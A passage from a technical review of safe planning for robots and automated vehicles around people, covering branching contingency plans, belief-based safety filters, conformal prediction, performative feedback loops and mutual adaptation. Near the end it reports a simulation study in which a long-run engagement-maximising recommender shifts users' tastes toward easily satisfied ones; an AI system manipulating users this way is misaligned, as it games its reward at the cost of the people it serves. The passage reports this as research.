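A negative gap means the cars overlapped, which is a collision. The car that committed at 0.33 seconds had made only three observations. Raising its belief from 50% to 90% requires each observation to be at least 2.1 times as probable under the true manoeuvre as under the other. Whether its starting belief was correct or evenly split, this car also ended further from its goal than the car that waited.

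The starting belief hardly affected the gap for the car that waited. With a wrong belief, that car made less progress, presumably because the model took longer to learn and the car had to guard against both manoeuvres in the meantime. Even so, it ended nearer its goal than the car that guarded against both throughout.

These are averages over runs that varied widely. With an even starting belief, the standard deviation of the waiting car's gap was 0.77 metres, more than the average gap, so the table doesn't show that every run was free of collisions. Bajcsy and colleagues included the early time to illustrate the danger of an uninformed choice, and another rule of thumb might have done better. Their worst-case time covers only drivers whose every steering action has a probability of at least 27% under the model. It doesn't protect against a driver who steers more erratically or changes plans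 after the car has committed.

### How long to keep both options open

The time needed to learn sets a lower limit on the branching time, and the vehicle's motion sets an upper limit. In the opening example, the upper limit was 1.5 seconds. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) computes this upper limit as the last moment at which the vehicle can still enter any of the driving corridors it may need, given its predictions. If the lower limit exceeds the upper limit, no branching time is safe at the current speed, and the vehicle has to slow down.

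Many planners estimate the lower limit instead of computing a worst case. According to Zheng and colleagues, some planners branch when the vehicle's planned paths for different predictions are more than a set distance apart, and others branch when the predictions themselves differ enough. Both rules are fast but depend on carefully tuned thresholds.

Another approach is to predict the belief itself. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) extends a method of this kind from Peters and colleagues. For each hypothesis, the planner simulates a person who behaves as that hypothesis predicts and finds the first step at which the remaining uncertainty falls below a threshold. The latest of these steps becomes the branching time. The planner measures uncertainty as normalised entropy, which is 1 for an even belief and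 0 for certainty. With two hypotheses, the entropy is 0.47 for a 90% belief in one of them and 0.08 for a 99% belief.

This estimate is more optimistic than a worst-case time because it assumes that people behave typically for their type. In the opening example, the estimate could be 0.6 seconds when the worst case is 2.4 seconds. A team could use the estimate to improve efficiency, but would need another safeguard for encounters with people whose behavior is hard to interpret.

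When there are several people in the scene, a single branching time often doesn't suit all of them. If a robot has to pass two people crossing a road, and one sets off a second or two after the other, the robot will learn their intentions at different times. A branching time that suits the first person makes the robot commit too early for the second, while a later one that suits the second stops it from using what it already knows about the first.

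Lechardoy and colleagues therefore give each person a separate branching time. With this change, the robot passed both people safely and in time in 94 of 100 simulated encounters, compared with 66 for the old planner. The old planner had succeeded in four of the encounters where the new one failed. In some of the new planner's six failures, the robot stopped because its earlier movements had left it no way past the second person. In others, the planning calculation did not converge, which led to safety violations. Computing a plan took 0.46 seconds on average, longer than the 0.2-second simulated step, so the planner was too slow to run in real time on the computer used.

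### Including future learning in the plan

The fourth policy needs no branching time because it updates the belief at every step of the safety calculation. This is how Hu and colleagues computed the driving policy in *Deception Game*. The joint state z again combines the physical positions x with the car's belief, but now the car acts as well as the person. Leaving out the car's destination, the value of a joint state is

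V(z) = the smaller of g(x) and max over the car's actions of [ min over the person's permitted actions of V(next z) ]

The function g(x) measures the current safety margin and is negative after a failure, such as a collision or leaving the road. V(z) is the smallest margin from now on if the car always takes its best action and the person always takes the most harmful permitted one. If V(z) is zero or more, the car can stay safe.

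The actions a person is assumed to be able to take depend on the current belief about what type of person they are. In the road-crossing scene, a pedestrian can move across the road at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, and a Segway rider at up to 8 metres per second in one direction. While each type has a probability of at least 20%, the car has to allow for both. Once the probability of a Segway rider falls below 20%, the car allows for someone who can cover 2 metres in the next second instead of 8.

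The car can add a type back later if its belief in that type rises, for example because the person starts to move more like a Segway rider. That type's actions then become permitted again. The calculation accounts for this from the start, so the car keeps enough room to respond. It also accounts for what the car's own movements may reveal about the person.

All of this assumes that people act only like types the car still considers probable enough. Hu and colleagues call this the inference hypothesis. It means that if the car considers a type too improbable, the car's belief has to change before the person acts like that type.

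A Segway rider waiting at the kerb could break this assumption. The model treats the midpoint of each type's range of velocities as its most typical behaviour, and for a pedestrian that midpoint is standing still. The longer the rider waits, the higher the probability the car assigns to this being a pedestrian. If the probability of a Segway rider has fallen below the 20% threshold when the rider sets off at 6 metres per second, the car has not allowed for that movement. A lower threshold makes this failure rarer, and with a threshold of zero the car again allows for the movements of every type.

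Hu and colleagues first compared four policies on the same 1,000 randomised encounters, using a version of this scene small enough to solve almost exactly. One policy, which they call contingency planning, has no branching time. It guards against every type that is currently probable enough but treats the others as ruled out for good.

| Policy | Failures when the assumption held | Failures when people could break it | Average time to finish when it held |
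|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the best guess | 11% | 16.4% | 4.5 s |
| Rule out improbable types for good | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.2 s |
| Guard against everything | 0% | 0% | 6.3 s |
| Include future learning | 0% | 3.3% | 4.7 s |

When the assumption held, the policy that accounted for future learning was as safe as the policy that guarded against everything and nearly as fast as the one that trusted the best guess. When people could violate the assumption, it was only slightly safer than the policy that permanently ruled types out. Violations did not affect the policy that ignored the belief.

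One illustrated encounter shows how the policies perform when the starting belief is wrong. The car started with a 92% probability that the person would not cross the road, and every other destination was below the threshold, but the person later turned round abruptly. With the policy that included future learning, the car updated its belief, slowed down and got past safely. It hit the person under both the policy that relied on the best guess and the one that ruled types out for good. Under the policy that guarded against everything, it stopped and never got through. A car can therefore avoid a collision despite a wrong starting belief if it has room to correct it, but one encounter doesn't show how often that happens.

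### What happens when the belief is wrong

Hu and colleagues trained neural networks for all four policies in the full, 18-dimensional version of the scene. They tested each policy against an opponent that had learned to cause failures, first limiting the opponent to actions the belief allowed and then removing that limit. They also tested each policy against an ordinary walker. Each cell shows the share of 1,000 encounters that ended in failure, then the share in which the car got through safely within 10 seconds.

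| Policy | Opponent within the assumption | Opponent free to break it | Ordinary walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the best guess | 40.7% / 59.3% | 62.5% / 37.5% | 10.3% / 89.7% |
| Rule out improbable types for good | 31.2% / 60.5% | 51.3% / 46.4% | 6.0% / 85.5% |
| Guard against everything | 22.3% / 15.4% | 8.1% / 15.6% | 5.2% / 45.5% |
| Include future learning | 5.7% / 94.1% | 36.4% / 63.6% | 0.5% / 99.3% |

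The ranking of the last two policies reverses when the person can act in ways the car's belief rules out. Including future learning lets the car use gaps that are safe only if the person acts as the belief allows. If the person doesn't, the car may already be too close to avoid a collision. A car that guards against everything the person could do doesn't rely on its belief, so a false belief can't lead it into such a gap.

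Still, the cautious policy's 8.1% failure rate is weak evidence of safety, because the car timed out in about three quarters of those encounters and got through safely in only 15.6%. It failed roughly once for every two safe passages, about the same ratio as the policy that included future learning. Waiting does no direct harm and the car could try again, but a policy that rarely gets through has also had less exposure to danger.

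There are two reasons for caution with all these numbers. The policy that guards against everything had no failures in the small version of the scene, so its failures here probably come from the neural approximation. It also failed more often against the restricted opponent (22.3%) than against the unrestricted one (8.1%), although a perfect opponent with more options would do at least as much harm. The trained opponents were therefore not worst cases, and a better one might cause more failures.

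The comparison implies that designers should treat the accuracy of the belief as a safety requirement. If the belief is usually right, a policy that uses it can be both safer and faster than one that doesn't. But designers also need a way to recognise when the belief is likely to be wrong, and a more cautious way for the car to act in those situations.

### Certifying a filter that relies on beliefs

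Hu turned the policy into a safety filter, which checks each planned action and replaces it if it could lead to a failure. The filter computes the value of the joint state that would follow the planned action. If this value is at least δ, a margin that the designer chooses, the car carries out the action. Otherwise, the car switches to a fallback policy trained to keep it safe. A larger δ makes the car switch earlier.

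Because the filter uses neural networks, Hu certified it by sampling. Of 20,000 simulated encounters that started in the filter's safe region, each lasting 10 seconds, 438 ended in failure. When a test includes failures, the engineer looks for the smallest failure rate ε that satisfies

Σ C(N, i) × ε^i × (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k

Here N is the number of encounters, k is the number of failures, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i encounters out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε. Hu set β to one in 100,000, so a true rate above ε would produce k or fewer failures at most once in 100,000 tests. The observed failure rate was 2.19%, or 438 failures. For that result ε is 2.66%, which gives a certified safety level of 97.34%. ε is higher than the observed rate because it allows for luck in the test.

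Most of the failures involved a false belief. In 475 of the 20,000 encounters, the person at some point acted outside the set that the belief allowed, and 338 of these (71%) ended in failure. Of the other 19,525 encounters, 100 (about 0.5%) failed.

Raising δ to 0.7 increased the certified level to 98.7% but shrank the safe region everywhere, even where the car's beliefs are reliable. As an alternative, Hu trained a classifier on a million simulated encounters to predict from the starting state whether the belief would stay accurate. The trusted inference region contains the states that the filter marks as safe and for which the classifier predicts accurate beliefs. If the car is outside this region at the start of an encounter, it hands control to a human driver or switches to a more conservative filter.

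A second test with 20,000 starting states, all from the trusted region, produced 107 failures and a certified safety level of 99.21%. In 101 of these failures (94%), the belief was wrong at some point. The classifier had missed some difficult cases, which accounted for almost all the remaining failures.

The two certified levels don't cover the same encounters, because the 99.21% does not apply to states that the classifier rejects, which made up 4.67% of the states in a separate test. If the classifier had rejected the same share in the first test, about 930 of those encounters would have started outside the trusted region. At the failure rate of the second test, the rest would account for only about 100 of the 438 failures, leaving more than 330 among the rejected 930, a rate of over a third. This rough estimate suggests that the classifier separates out the most dangerous encounters without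 making them safer. Their outcome depends on the human driver or the conservative filter, which the certificate doesn't cover.

The certificate also applies to only one simulated opponent. Hu argues that this opponent is a demanding test because it was good at exploiting the car's beliefs, and that less aggressive people should cause fewer failures. That is plausible for ordinary pedestrians, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

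Hu's guarantee also assumes that the car's actions don't change the distribution of encounters. But pedestrians respond to cars, and may cross differently if a filter makes the car bolder or more hesitant. Hu acknowledges that the guarantee may not hold if they do. Even if it holds, a 0.79% limit on failures allows about one failure in every 127 encounters with this opponent. That rate would be far too high on a public road, though this opponent, unlike real pedestrians, was trying to cause a collision.

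### Evidence from real people and vehicles

There is little evidence about how well these methods work with real people. Bajcsy and colleagues, Peters and colleagues, Lechardoy and colleagues, and Hu all tested their planners or filters on simulated people. Hu and colleagues also replayed one recorded vehicle from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real traffic recordings. All three policies they tried got through the junction, so the test couldn't show which was best. The recorded driver also couldn't respond to the automated car, and such responses are an important part of what these methods try to predict.

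Zheng and colleagues mention contingency planners that prepare for road users hidden behind obstacles and have run on real automated vehicles, with computing times of tens of milliseconds. The tests show that a vehicle can compute branching plans quickly enough, but they aren't evidence about a car that is learning a particular person's intentions. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a safety filter for assisted racing that changes the human driver's actions as little as possible and uses no explicit model of the driver's intentions. This prevents failures caused by false beliefs about those intentions, but the filter also can't use what it might have learned about the driver.

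Zheng and colleagues recommend using large sets of recorded traffic to test planners that deal with uncertain intentions. They argue that collision rates alone are not enough, because serious failures are rare. They suggest also reporting the smallest distance to a failure during critical events, the progress lost in ordinary traffic compared with a planner that prepares for no contingencies, and the share of prepared manoeuvres that the vehicle goes on to use. A planner with a low share isn't necessarily too cautious, since most of the dangers it prepares for will never occur.

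## Keeping prediction errors within a stated rate

A planner that relies on its model's probabilities can act dangerously when those probabilities are wrong. Conformal prediction instead measures uncertainty from the model's past errors. It uses these errors to size a region around each new prediction so that the person is inside it at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time.

### Sizing a region from past errors

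Suppose a robot predicts where a pedestrian will be one second from now. It has recorded the error of each of 99 earlier predictions, measured as the distance between the predicted and actual positions. The robot sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the 95th. If that error is 0.6 metres, it draws a circle with a radius of 0.6 metres around the next position it predicts.

The next error, sorted in with the 99 old ones, can take any of 100 places. If nothing distinguishes it from the old errors, each place is equally likely, so there is a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 95th old error and the pedestrian is inside the circle. In general, with N past errors and an allowed miss rate α, the radius is the k-th smallest error, where

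k = (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

This works for any model, because a poor model has larger errors and so gets a larger circle. For a 95% rate, the robot needs at least 19 past errors. It must also record each error before the model learns from that outcome, or the errors will look too small.

The 95% is an average over all the sets of past errors the robot might have collected. The coverage from any one set varies around that average, as *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) points out. With 99 past errors, the true coverage is typically about 2 percentage points away from 95%, and with 999, about 0.7 points.

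### When old errors stop being a guide

Errors are exchangeable if shuffling their order would not change their probabilities. The argument about places depends on this, and a change in the person or an update to the model breaks it by changing the errors. Suppose the errors follow a two-dimensional bell curve and then all double in size because people start hurrying for a train. A circle that used to miss 5% of the time now misses 47%.

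Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, demonstrated the problem with county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election. They ordered about 3,000 counties from east to west, roughly as results arrive on election night. Prediction regions with a fixed 90% target contained the actual vote totals well under 90% of the time when the results reached a new time zone.

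### Correcting the region after every outcome

Their remedy, adaptive conformal inference, keeps a running level and adjusts it after each outcome. At a level of 5%, the radius is the error that 95% of past errors don't exceed. The update is

new level = old level + γ × (α − miss)

where α is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and "miss" is 1 if the person was outside the region and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.01, each hit raises the level by 0.05 percentage points, which shrinks the region slightly. Each miss lowers it by 0.95 points, which enlarges the region. In the election data, this kept coverage near 90% throughout.

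If the level falls below zero, the region becomes unlimited and the next outcome has to be a hit. If the level rises above 100%, the region is empty and the next outcome has to be a miss. The level therefore can't go far outside the range from 0 to 100%. Since its total movement is γ times the gap between the expected and the actual number of misses, that gap is limited too. After T steps from a starting level α₁,

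|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T × γ)

This bound holds whatever people do. But with a target and starting level of 5% and a step size of 0.01, it allows a miss rate of up to 14.6% over 1,000 steps and up to 6.0% over 10,000 steps, which take about 17 minutes at ten steps a second.

The formula limits both too many and too few misses, but a separate bound on too many is tighter. If the system starts at a level of 5%, it can have at most six more misses than the target allows, so its miss rate is at most 5.6% over the first 1,000 steps and 5.06% over the first 10,000.

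The larger figure is still a reasonable guide to what can happen later. If a pedestrian stands still for a minute and every prediction is a hit, the level climbs from 5% to 35%, so the region covers only 65% of past errors. If the pedestrian then sets off unexpectedly, the system can miss 37 times in a row, over 3.7 seconds, before the region becomes unlimited. After a longer run of hits, the miss rate over the next 1,000 steps can reach about 15%.

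A larger step makes the region respond faster and tightens the bound:

| Step size | Misses in a row before the region is unlimited, from a level of 5% | Permitted misses, 1,000 steps | Permitted misses, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 11 | 24.1% | 6.9% |
| 0.01 | 6 | 14.6% | 6.0% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6.1% | 5.1% |

A large step makes the prediction region unstable. With a step of 0.1, a single miss at a level of 5% makes the region unlimited for almost a second, so a robot that avoids the region has to brake. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments because it kept the levels fairly stable while still adapting to changes.

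### Planning around the region

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) builds these regions into a planner. At each step, the planner predicts several steps ahead, computes a separate radius for each prediction, and looks for a path that stays outside all the circles. When a region would be unlimited, the planner instead uses the furthest the obstacle could physically move in one step. The safety guarantee covers only the one-step-ahead prediction and assumes that the planner always finds a permissible path.

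Dixit and colleagues tested it on a simulated drone dodging a frisbee, with 1,000 runs for each setting. With an allowed miss rate of 5%, the drone avoided the frisbee in every run where the planner found a path. Its closest distance to the frisbee in those runs averaged 2.74, compared with 4.97 and 4.25 for two other methods. But the planner found a path in only 80.9% of runs, compared with 90.3% and 97.6% for the other methods. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to sudden jumps in the size of the regions when the step is too large. The test provides little evidence about people, because a frisbee doesn't react to the drone or choose to change course.

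### Adjusting the robot's caution directly

A region that covers everyone can be larger than a robot needs. Someone on the far side of a square may be very hard to predict, but this doesn't matter if the robot isn't going there. Conformal decision theory therefore skips the region and adjusts how boldly the robot acts. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use a single setting λ, where higher means bolder, and update it with

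new λ = old λ + η × (ε − loss)

The loss is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how badly the last decision turned out, ε is the target for its average, and η is the step size. After t steps,

average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K) / t

Here λ₁ is the starting value of λ, and λ_safe is a setting cautious enough that the average loss over K steps at or below it stays within the target. Suppose λ₁ is 0.5 above λ_safe, η is 0.05, and K is 20. With a target of 5%, the bound is 8% over 1,000 steps and 5.3% over 10,000.

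A safe setting may not exist, because a cyclist can ride into a robot that has already stopped. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that whether one exists depends on the application.

In a test on recorded pedestrians from the Stanford Drone Dataset, the method planned a robot's path through the crowd, adjusting λ to keep the average distance to the nearest person at two metres or more. The robot crossed faster than one using adaptive conformal inference at every step size tested. It collided with people when the step size was close to zero, because it then barely learned to avoid them. Even a robot that meets its target can collide, since 99 time steps at 2.1 metres and one at zero still average more than two metres. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) applies the same update to safety filters for groups of robots, with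 a similar bound on average loss.

### Setting a margin for the situation

Conformal risk control also limits an average loss, but it usually chooses the setting from calibration data before use. The loss can measure how far an error exceeded a margin, not only whether it did. For example, a designer might have 100 exchangeable calibration cases, a target of 5%, and a loss between 0 and 1 that grows as the setting gets less cautious. The designer then picks the least cautious setting whose average loss on those cases is at most 4.05%. This limit is below 5% to allow for the one new case.

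Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, use a variant to set the margin of a safety filter. The filter allows only actions that keep a measure of separation from falling too quickly, and the margin covers errors in predicting what people will do next. They computed suitable margins from simulated encounters, then trained a small neural network to choose one based on the current situation. The table gives the results of 500 simulated runs through crowds, whose movements came from a model trained on recorded pedestrians.

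| Method | Collisions | Safety violations | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with no margin for prediction error | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Margin chosen for the situation | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |
| Sampling-based planner | 34.4% | 81.2% | 77.6% |

The chosen margin greatly reduced collisions while still letting the robot make progress. It fell short of the 99% safety target, which Gonzales and colleagues attribute to errors in the network. Part of the difficulty is that the guarantee applies only to a single time step. If each step is independently 99% safe, 55% of 80-step encounters still include a violation. The margins were also calibrated offline, and the researchers expect the method to do worse if the people the robot encounters behave differently from those in the data.

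### Allowing for the effect of a new plan

The robot itself can cause such a difference, because pedestrians may move differently once a smaller region lets a car drive faster.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, handle this by limiting how much the plan can change between rounds of data collection. In each round, the car repeats one plan many times and finds the radius q that would have contained the pedestrian's whole path at the target rate. Before changing the plan, it adds an allowance for how far the change could shift that path. If q is no larger than the current radius r, then

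new r = (q + κ × r) / (1 + κ)

where κ is the furthest the path could shift for each metre of change in the radius. With a current radius of 2 metres, a q of 1 metre and a κ of 0.25, the new radius is 1.2 metres. Since the radius changes by 0.8 metres, the pedestrian's path could shift by 0.2 metres, which is exactly the allowance.

The first test simulated a car and a pedestrian who moved away from it, a reaction the car's prediction left out. The target coverage was 90%, with 1,000 runs per round. With the allowance, the radius settled near 0.78 metres and coverage stayed at the target. When the car recalibrated without the allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius had settled. When the car calibrated only once, the radius was about 0.54 metres and coverage fell to near zero.

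In the second test, a quadcopter flew among five others, and the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1. Every method avoided all collisions, so this test couldn't show which was safest. The test used a κ of 0.6, which is low enough for the safety guarantee (κ below 1) but too high for the proof that the radius settles (κ below one third).

This guarantee is more useful than a long-run average because it covers each whole encounter under the new plan. But it requires the team to know how strongly people can react to the vehicle, which is easy to determine in a simulation but hard on a street. Each round also has up to a 5% chance of an unrepresentative sample, so a team can't count on the guarantee holding for 20 rounds in a row.

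If the cause of a change is visible, such as heavier traffic, the robot can calibrate for the new conditions instead. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to produce realistic prediction errors for the conditions the robot observes, and added a margin for the generator's own inaccuracy. Across ten simulated environments, this kept coverage at its 90% target with almost no collisions. Regions based on one fixed set of data led to frequent safety violations when the robot couldn't replan. The margin has to be at least as large as the generator's real error, which nobody can know without data or prior knowledge about the new conditions.

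### What an average rate permits

Suppose a pedestrian turns towards the road in 5% of time steps and walks straight ahead in the rest. A predicted region that contains the pedestrian on every straight step and misses on every turn meets a 5% error target exactly, even though the turns are the steps that matter. An even less useful method, which ignores the pedestrian and predicts an unlimited region 19 times out of 20 and an empty one otherwise, also misses 5% of the time.

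Gonzales and colleagues criticise average guarantees for this reason, as do Rahaman and colleagues. The defence is that no stronger guarantee is possible without assumptions about people. If the pedestrian may do anything at the next step, a predicted region is certain to be right only if it contains every physically possible position. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) likewise describes the average guarantee as the weaker one that still holds when changes may be large, sudden and unknown.

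Gibbs and Candès also show that the method does better when changes are gradual. Under some simplifying assumptions, the chance of a miss at each time step then stays near the target on average. Their bound is loose. With a step size of 0.01 and no change at all, it allows a typical gap of up to 7 percentage points. The evidence from data is stronger. In predictions of stock price volatility, the miss rate over any two-year period stayed within the range that chance alone would produce, including during the 2008 financial crisis.

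How well this works depends on how the system measures errors. When Gibbs and Candès stopped dividing each error by the predicted volatility, coverage varied much more. A robotics team could divide each error by the person's speed, so that errors for walkers and runners are comparable.

An average over everyone can also hide a high miss rate for some people. If 90% of predictions concern adults and miss 1% of the time, and 10% concern children and miss 41% of the time, the overall rate is 5%. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) extends the adaptive method to give guarantees for each of several groups, which may overlap. These guarantees can cover any group the designer has defined and the robot can recognise, but not one particular child, whom the robot may see for only a few seconds.

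### Late and missing outcomes

The adaptive update depends on whether the last prediction was right. A prediction three seconds ahead takes three seconds to check, so at ten steps a second about 30 predictions are waiting to be checked. If a person suddenly starts to run, six misses bring the level from 5% to below zero, but the 30 predictions made with the old region have yet to be checked. If they miss too, the level falls to 29 points below zero, and the region stays unlimited for nearly a minute. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns of this kind of overshoot.

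Gibbs and Candès left delays as an open problem. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that a long-run guarantee can still hold with delays of up to D steps, although the overshoot terms in the bound become D times as large.

A robot can't observe some outcomes, because the person walks behind a van or the system can't keep track of everyone. If it skips those outcomes, it controls the miss rate only among people it can still see. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proposes choosing which predictions to follow, and for how long, so that the average loss still approaches its target. Feedback can also be one-sided. If a camera searches for people only inside the predicted region, it finds them only when the prediction was right. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*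 (2026) develops a method for this kind of feedback.

### What regret bounds add

A miss rate doesn't show whether the regions were needlessly large. Online learning, the study of algorithms that make a decision, see the result and adjust, measures this with regret:

regret = total loss of the choices made − total loss of the best single fixed choice

A loss for choosing a radius can add 0.95 for each metre by which the person was outside the region and 0.05 for each metre of unnecessary radius. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average loss approaches or beats that of the best fixed radius chosen in hindsight. An unlimited region has an unlimited loss, so the method that ignores the pedestrian scores badly.

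Ramalingam and colleagues show that low regret guarantees the right miss rate when the data are independent and come from one unchanging source, but not when the data can change arbitrarily. Swap regret, a stricter measure, also measures whether the system would have done better by consistently replacing one of its choices with another, such as using 1.2 metres every time it used 1 metre. They closely connect low swap regret to having the right miss rate separately for each radius the system uses.

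Regret bounds limit accumulated loss but not the harm from any single error. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, one collision in 10,000 steps adds at most 0.0001 to the average. A robot could injure someone and still meet both its regret bound and its target rate, so the team also needs to set limits on speed and distance that apply at every step.

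## When people change in response to the model

A delivery robot on a busy pavement predicts how far people will step aside for it. If it predicts that they will move a long way, it drives faster and leaves them less room, so they move further than they otherwise would. The robot then records how far they moved and refits its model to these data. This creates a feedback loop, because the model's predictions influence the behaviour it is later fitted to.

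*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default for a loan applicant. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it is about.

### When repeated refitting settles

Most learning theory assumes that the data come from one fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model in use, and study what happens when a team deploys a model, collects data, refits the model and deploys it again. Suppose people step aside for the delivery robot by 1 + k × θ metres on average, where θ is the distance the model predicts and k measures how strongly people react to the driving that results. With plenty of data, a least-squares fit gives the average, so each round of refitting gives

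new θ = 1 + k × old θ

| Round | Estimate with k = 0.5 | Estimate with k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 2 | 1.5 m | 2.1 m |
| 5 | 1.94 m | 6.1 m |
| 10 | 2.00 m | 15.9 m |

With k = 0.5, the estimate settles at 2 metres, where prediction and behaviour agree. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point, because refitting no longer changes the model. With k = 1.1, every round moves the estimate further than the last, and it passes 15 metres in the tenth. The width of a real pavement would limit how far people could move long before then, but the loop would keep pushing them towards that limit.

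For models in general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the furthest the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. γ and β describe the loss, the measure of error that the fit minimises. γ is the least the loss curves upwards, and β is the most its slope can change for each unit of change in the parameters or the data. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the pavement example ε is the size of k, so 0.5 meets the condition and 1.1 doesn't. Each refit leaves at most εβ/γ of the remaining distance to the stable point, which is why the estimate covers half that distance in every round when k is 0.5.

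*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence if any of its assumptions fails. Some loops have no stable point. For example, if a navigation app predicts that a road will be jammed, drivers avoid it and it stays clear. If the app then predicts a clear road, drivers fill it. An app that refits to the latest data will alternate between the two predictions indefinitely.

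*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that refitting on data from earlier versions of the model as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than refitting on the latest data alone. In the pavement example, if people overcorrect against the prediction (k = −1.1), refitting on the latest round alone makes the estimate swing more and more widely, while refitting on the last two rounds together brings it to about 0.48 metres. If people's reactions reinforce the prediction (k = +1.1), the estimate still grows without limit when refitted on two rounds, only more slowly.

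A team can measure k by running two fixed versions of the model and comparing how people behave. If people step aside 1.5 metres when the model predicts 1 metre, and 2 metres when it predicts 2, k is 0.5. The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same behaviour, but k may change over time as people get used to robots or get tired of them.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong behaviour

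A loop can settle at a bad outcome. At the stable point of 2 metres, the delivery robot's predictions are right on average, so checking prediction errors would not reveal a problem. But people step aside twice as far as they would for a robot that expected them not to move. To notice this, a team would have to measure the distance itself or how often people step into the road.

Choosing the model with the lowest error can strengthen its influence on people. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias shifts towards the prediction, and the same numbers could describe a robot predicting on which side a pedestrian will pass. Suppose 70% of pedestrians would pass on the nearer side if the robot predicted 50%, and every 10 points added to the prediction add 2 points to the true share. The stable prediction is 75%, which matches the true share, and its average squared error is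 0.188. A prediction of 83% is too high, because only 77% of pedestrians then pass on the nearer side, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.183. The error falls because the exaggerated prediction makes people behave more uniformly, and so more predictably. A system that tries different models and keeps the one with the lowest error in use could therefore push people towards predictable behaviour, although nobody designed it to.

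### Robots and people adapting to each other

Some robots are designed to influence people. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) studied a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The robot works better facing the door because its sensor then has a clear view, but the person may want to turn the table the other way. The robot's model includes the person's adaptability α, the probability that they will switch to the robot's way after a disagreement.

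The robot considers five values of α, from 0 to 1, and updates the probability of each as it observes the person. If all five start equally probable and the person sticks to their own way twice, the probability that they never adapt (α = 0) rises from 20% to 53%. The robot insists on its own way while the person seems likely to adapt, and otherwise follows the person's.

The researchers tested this online with 69 participants, who watched videos of a simulated robot and clicked to choose which direction to turn the table. All of them initially preferred the less efficient direction. With the mutually adaptive robot, 57% switched to the more efficient direction, compared with 26% for a robot that had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. Participants also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than one that never gave way, but not as more satisfying to work with.

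In an earlier pilot with 30 people, the robot's model assumed that people remember only the previous step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept adapting to each other at the same time, so they swapped choices and still disagreed. When the person then returned to their original choice, which the robot had just adopted, the model counted this as the person adapting to the robot. Giving the model a memory of three steps described people's behaviour in this task much better.

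The participants could probably accept the purpose of this influence, since the robot could see better. But the designers decided which way was better, and the participants did not know the reason. The belief about α and the share of people who switched would have been the same if the designers had been wrong.

### Recommenders that shift the preferences they predict

A recommender system chooses which videos, songs or articles to show, using a model of what each user likes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect to see more of. In the simulation, users with certain tastes have a higher rationality coefficient β, so they choose less randomly and a recommender can get more engagement from them.

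One recommender maximised engagement at the current step, and another maximised it over the whole interaction using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour by trial and error to increase a reward. Each was scored on how much its choices appealed to users' current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
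|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises current engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for induced change | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender had the highest engagement because it shifted users' tastes toward ones that were easy to satisfy. By their original standards, what users ended up choosing had no value. The short-sighted recommender also shifted tastes, but less, so planning only one step ahead reduces the problem without removing it.

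Carroll and colleagues chose this simulation so that a recommender would gain by shifting people's tastes. It therefore shows that the incentive can lead a recommender to shift tastes, but not how often real recommenders do so.

### Training on live users

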